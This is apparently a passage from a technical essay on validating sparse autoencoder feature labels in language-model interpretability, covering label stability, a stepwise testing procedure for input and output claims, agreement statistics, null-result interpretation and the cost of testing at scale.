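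Less stable features also tend to get different labels. Song and colleagues labelled features from both runs automatically and had a language model rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10, for 20 pairs in each row:

| Similarity of the two directions | Number of pairs | Average similarity of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| .07–.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| .11–.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| .20–.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
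| .34–.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| .58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

About 83% of the pairs are in the last row, so most labels in this SAE would probably still apply in some form after retraining. They could still be wrong, because two runs could lead to the same mistaken label. Instability doesn't prove a label wrong either. In a simulation with more SAE features than true features, the learned features matched the true ones at .95 but matched each other across runs at only .77, because different runs found different good approximations.

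Stability matters most for claims that the model itself represents a concept, and much less for an input label that people use with only one SAE.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below draws together these proposals and the tests and failures that other studies report. None of the sources sets it out in this form, and it is untested as a whole.

1. Write the input claim and the output claim as separate predictions, such as "active on text about business competition" and "raises the logit of 'war' when active". Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate, which here means naming the tokens, the type of text and the range of activations. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, would also have researchers register the prediction before they generate the test data.
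2. Test the input claim on unseen passages from the whole activation range. The negatives should include passages that use the same words in other contexts and passages that activate neighbouring features. The label should also beat the neighbours' labels and any simple rule that ignores the label.
3. Test the output claim by intervening within the feature's natural range. Ablate the feature where it is active, and set it to a typical active value where it isn't. Keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and compare the change in the named tokens with the change from randomly chosen features of similar activity and size.
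4. Compare the result with the feature's weights, but don't count the weights as a separate vote.
5. Check whether the effect is consistent across contexts. If it isn't, narrow the claim and test the new version on fresh prompts.
6. Repeat the tests with another judge and a new sample of passages.

The fourth step departs from Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, which treats evidence from weights and activations as stronger together because each can reveal errors in the other. This is often true, but vocabulary projection and steering use the same decoder direction and output matrix, so in the last layers they will agree almost automatically. Campbell and Fiske would regard such agreement as closer to reliability than to validity. Projection can help suggest which tokens to test, and a mismatch between projection and steering is a reason to examine the later layers.

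For the fifth step, researchers can adapt a measure that Barez and colleagues propose for paraphrases of a prompt. If $s$ is the effect of the intervention on the named token in one context, the consistency across contexts is

$$K = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[s])^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If ablating a feature lowers the logit of "war" by 2 in each of four contexts, the mean drop is 2, the mean square is 4, and $K$ is 1. If the logit instead falls by 4 in two contexts and by 0 in the other two, the mean is still 2 but the mean square is 8, so $K$ is 0.5. A feature with the second pattern might need a narrower label, such as "raises 'war' after words such as 'trade'". $K$ can be 1 even when the effect is tiny, so researchers should report the effect size along with $K$. For a label that names an operation, $s$ should be the effect on the token that the label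 predicts for each prompt.

In the last step, the share of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading. If each judge passes 90% of labels, they would agree on .90 × .90 + .10 × .10 = 82% of them by chance. Suppose they actually agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, which Barez and colleagues recommend for human raters, measures the agreement beyond chance, which here is (.90 − .82)/(1 − .82) = .44. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these judges agree only moderately.

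### What each result allows

| Input claim | Output claim | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | two-part | "active on business competition; promotes 'war'" |
| Pass | Fail | input-only | "active on chess; no established effect" |
| Fail | Pass | output-only | "promotes 'hair'; inputs unclear" |
| Fail | Fail | none | the feature keeps its number |

A two-part label makes sense even when both parts name the same concept, as with Arabic script, because readers then know that someone has tested both the feature's inputs and its effects on outputs. An input-only label is enough for tracking which topics a model is processing, and an output-only label is enough for choosing a feature to steer with, but neither is enough for both tasks.

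A failed claim is worth rewriting once or twice, as long as each version is tested on new data. If it still fails, publishing no label is better than publishing a vague one, because people browsing a list of features have little reason to doubt a plausible phrase.

A pass in the output column shows only that changing the feature has the stated effect. Supporting a claim about the mechanism would also require the tests in the third row of Lamsiyah and colleagues' table.

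### When a failed output test is inconclusive

A failed output test can mean that the claim is false or that the test was inconclusive. The clearest refutation is an effect opposite to the one claimed. For example, if ablating the feature consistently raises the logit of "war", the feature doesn't promote that word in those contexts.

A result near zero is harder to interpret. Its meaning depends first on whether the test was precise enough. If the effect on a logit has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the margin of error for the average effect is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of prompts, or 0.4 with 25 prompts, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400. A null result on 25 prompts is therefore weak evidence against an effect of 0.2.

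Even a precise null result doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Other features may compensate for it, its effects may cancel out across contexts, or it may act through attention. Until further tests rule these out, the label should read "effect unknown" rather than "no effect".

Two competing claims about a feature's effect on outputs can also both fit the results. A feature that makes "school" more likely might promote words about education in general, or just words that usually follow "primary". Mechanistic Validity has a separate verdict for this, "underdetermined", and asks researchers to name the competing claims and an experiment that would distinguish them. Here, the experiment is to check whether the feature also promotes "election" in a text about politics.

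If an effect appears only above a feature's natural range, the label should include that condition, as in "makes the model decline when raised above its natural range".

### Four features

Four familiar features show how much evidence is usually missing.

| Feature | Evidence so far | Provisional label | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | the word activates it; very strong steering produces "school" | "active on 'primary'; effect unknown" | hard negatives such as "main" and "elementary"; ablation after "primary" |
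| "hair" | steering produces text about hair | "promotes 'hair' when amplified; inputs unclear" | a tested description of its inputs; ablation and steering within the natural range |
| Business and war | its top passages concern competition; its promoted tokens concern war | the two-part label, as a hypothesis | unseen passages, including reports of battles; ablation where "trade war" is likely |
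| Copying | ablating a whole set of features reduces copying | none for a single feature | ablation of one feature at a time, scored on the word each prompt requires |

Evidence might eventually justify a two-part label for the "primary" feature. The part about outputs would be "promotes words that often follow 'primary'". If this is correct, ablating the feature should make "school" less likely in a text about children.

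The most informative passages for the business feature are those that separate its two concepts. If reports of battles activate it as strongly as reports of takeovers, "competition" is too narrow. If reports of battles don't activate it, the two-part label becomes more plausible, and the remaining test is whether ablating the feature makes "war" less likely after "trade".

The copying features also have a discrimination problem, because most of the ones Hoang and colleagues found in one SAE also qualified for a task of recognising pairs of words. The label "copies the earlier word" may therefore describe the wrong operation, or the features may respond to something the two kinds of prompt share. Testing the features on prompts in the same format with nothing to copy would help distinguish these explanations.

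### Thresholds are conventions

All these verdicts depend on the threshold for passing. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration. The right threshold also depends on how the feature will be used. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of texts that contain policy violations and on 10% of those that don't, which gives it a balanced accuracy of .90. If one text in 1,000 contains a violation, using the feature to flag violations in 100,000 texts will produce 90 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags will be correct. The same accuracy might be good enough for someone browsing features for ideas.

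Researchers should therefore publish the scores and their margins of error along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a stricter threshold if a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Testing millions of features

Barez and colleagues warn that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies. But the costs of the individual tests differ enormously. The following rough estimates are for a million features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B:

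| Test | Approximate cost | Feasible for all features? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | under a minute on one GPU | yes |
| Detection, 100 passages per feature | $6,000 per judge | yes |
| Ablation and steering, 400 runs per feature | one GPU for a month | yes, for a small model |
| Exact matching with a second SAE | about a year of computation | no |
| Human review, two minutes per feature | 33,000 hours | no |

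The figure for detection scales up Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $588 for 100,000 features. It excludes the cost of writing the labels and finding hard negatives. The figure for interventions assumes passages of 128 tokens and a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. It covers measuring effects on chosen logits but not judging generated text. A model 100 times larger would need about 100 GPUs to finish in the same month. Gradients could narrow the search, because one backward pass from the logit for "war" estimates how much each feature in a layer affects that logit.

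Matching is slow because the time can grow with the cube of the number of features. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for 65,536 features, and a million would take roughly 3,500 times as long. Searching for each feature's nearest neighbour would be much faster, but two features could then share a match.

When so many features are tested, many will also pass by chance. If none of a million features had the claimed effect and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 50,000 would pass. Requiring them to pass again on new text would reduce this to about 2,500.

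A sensible approach would be to run projection and detection on every feature and reserve interventions for features that someone plans to use. People could then check a random sample of about 400 features, which is enough to estimate the share of valid labels to within 5 percentage points, however large the SAE is. For this sample, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. But a sample shows only how trustworthy the labels are on average, so any feature used as evidence in a safety assessment needs to go through the full set of tests itself.
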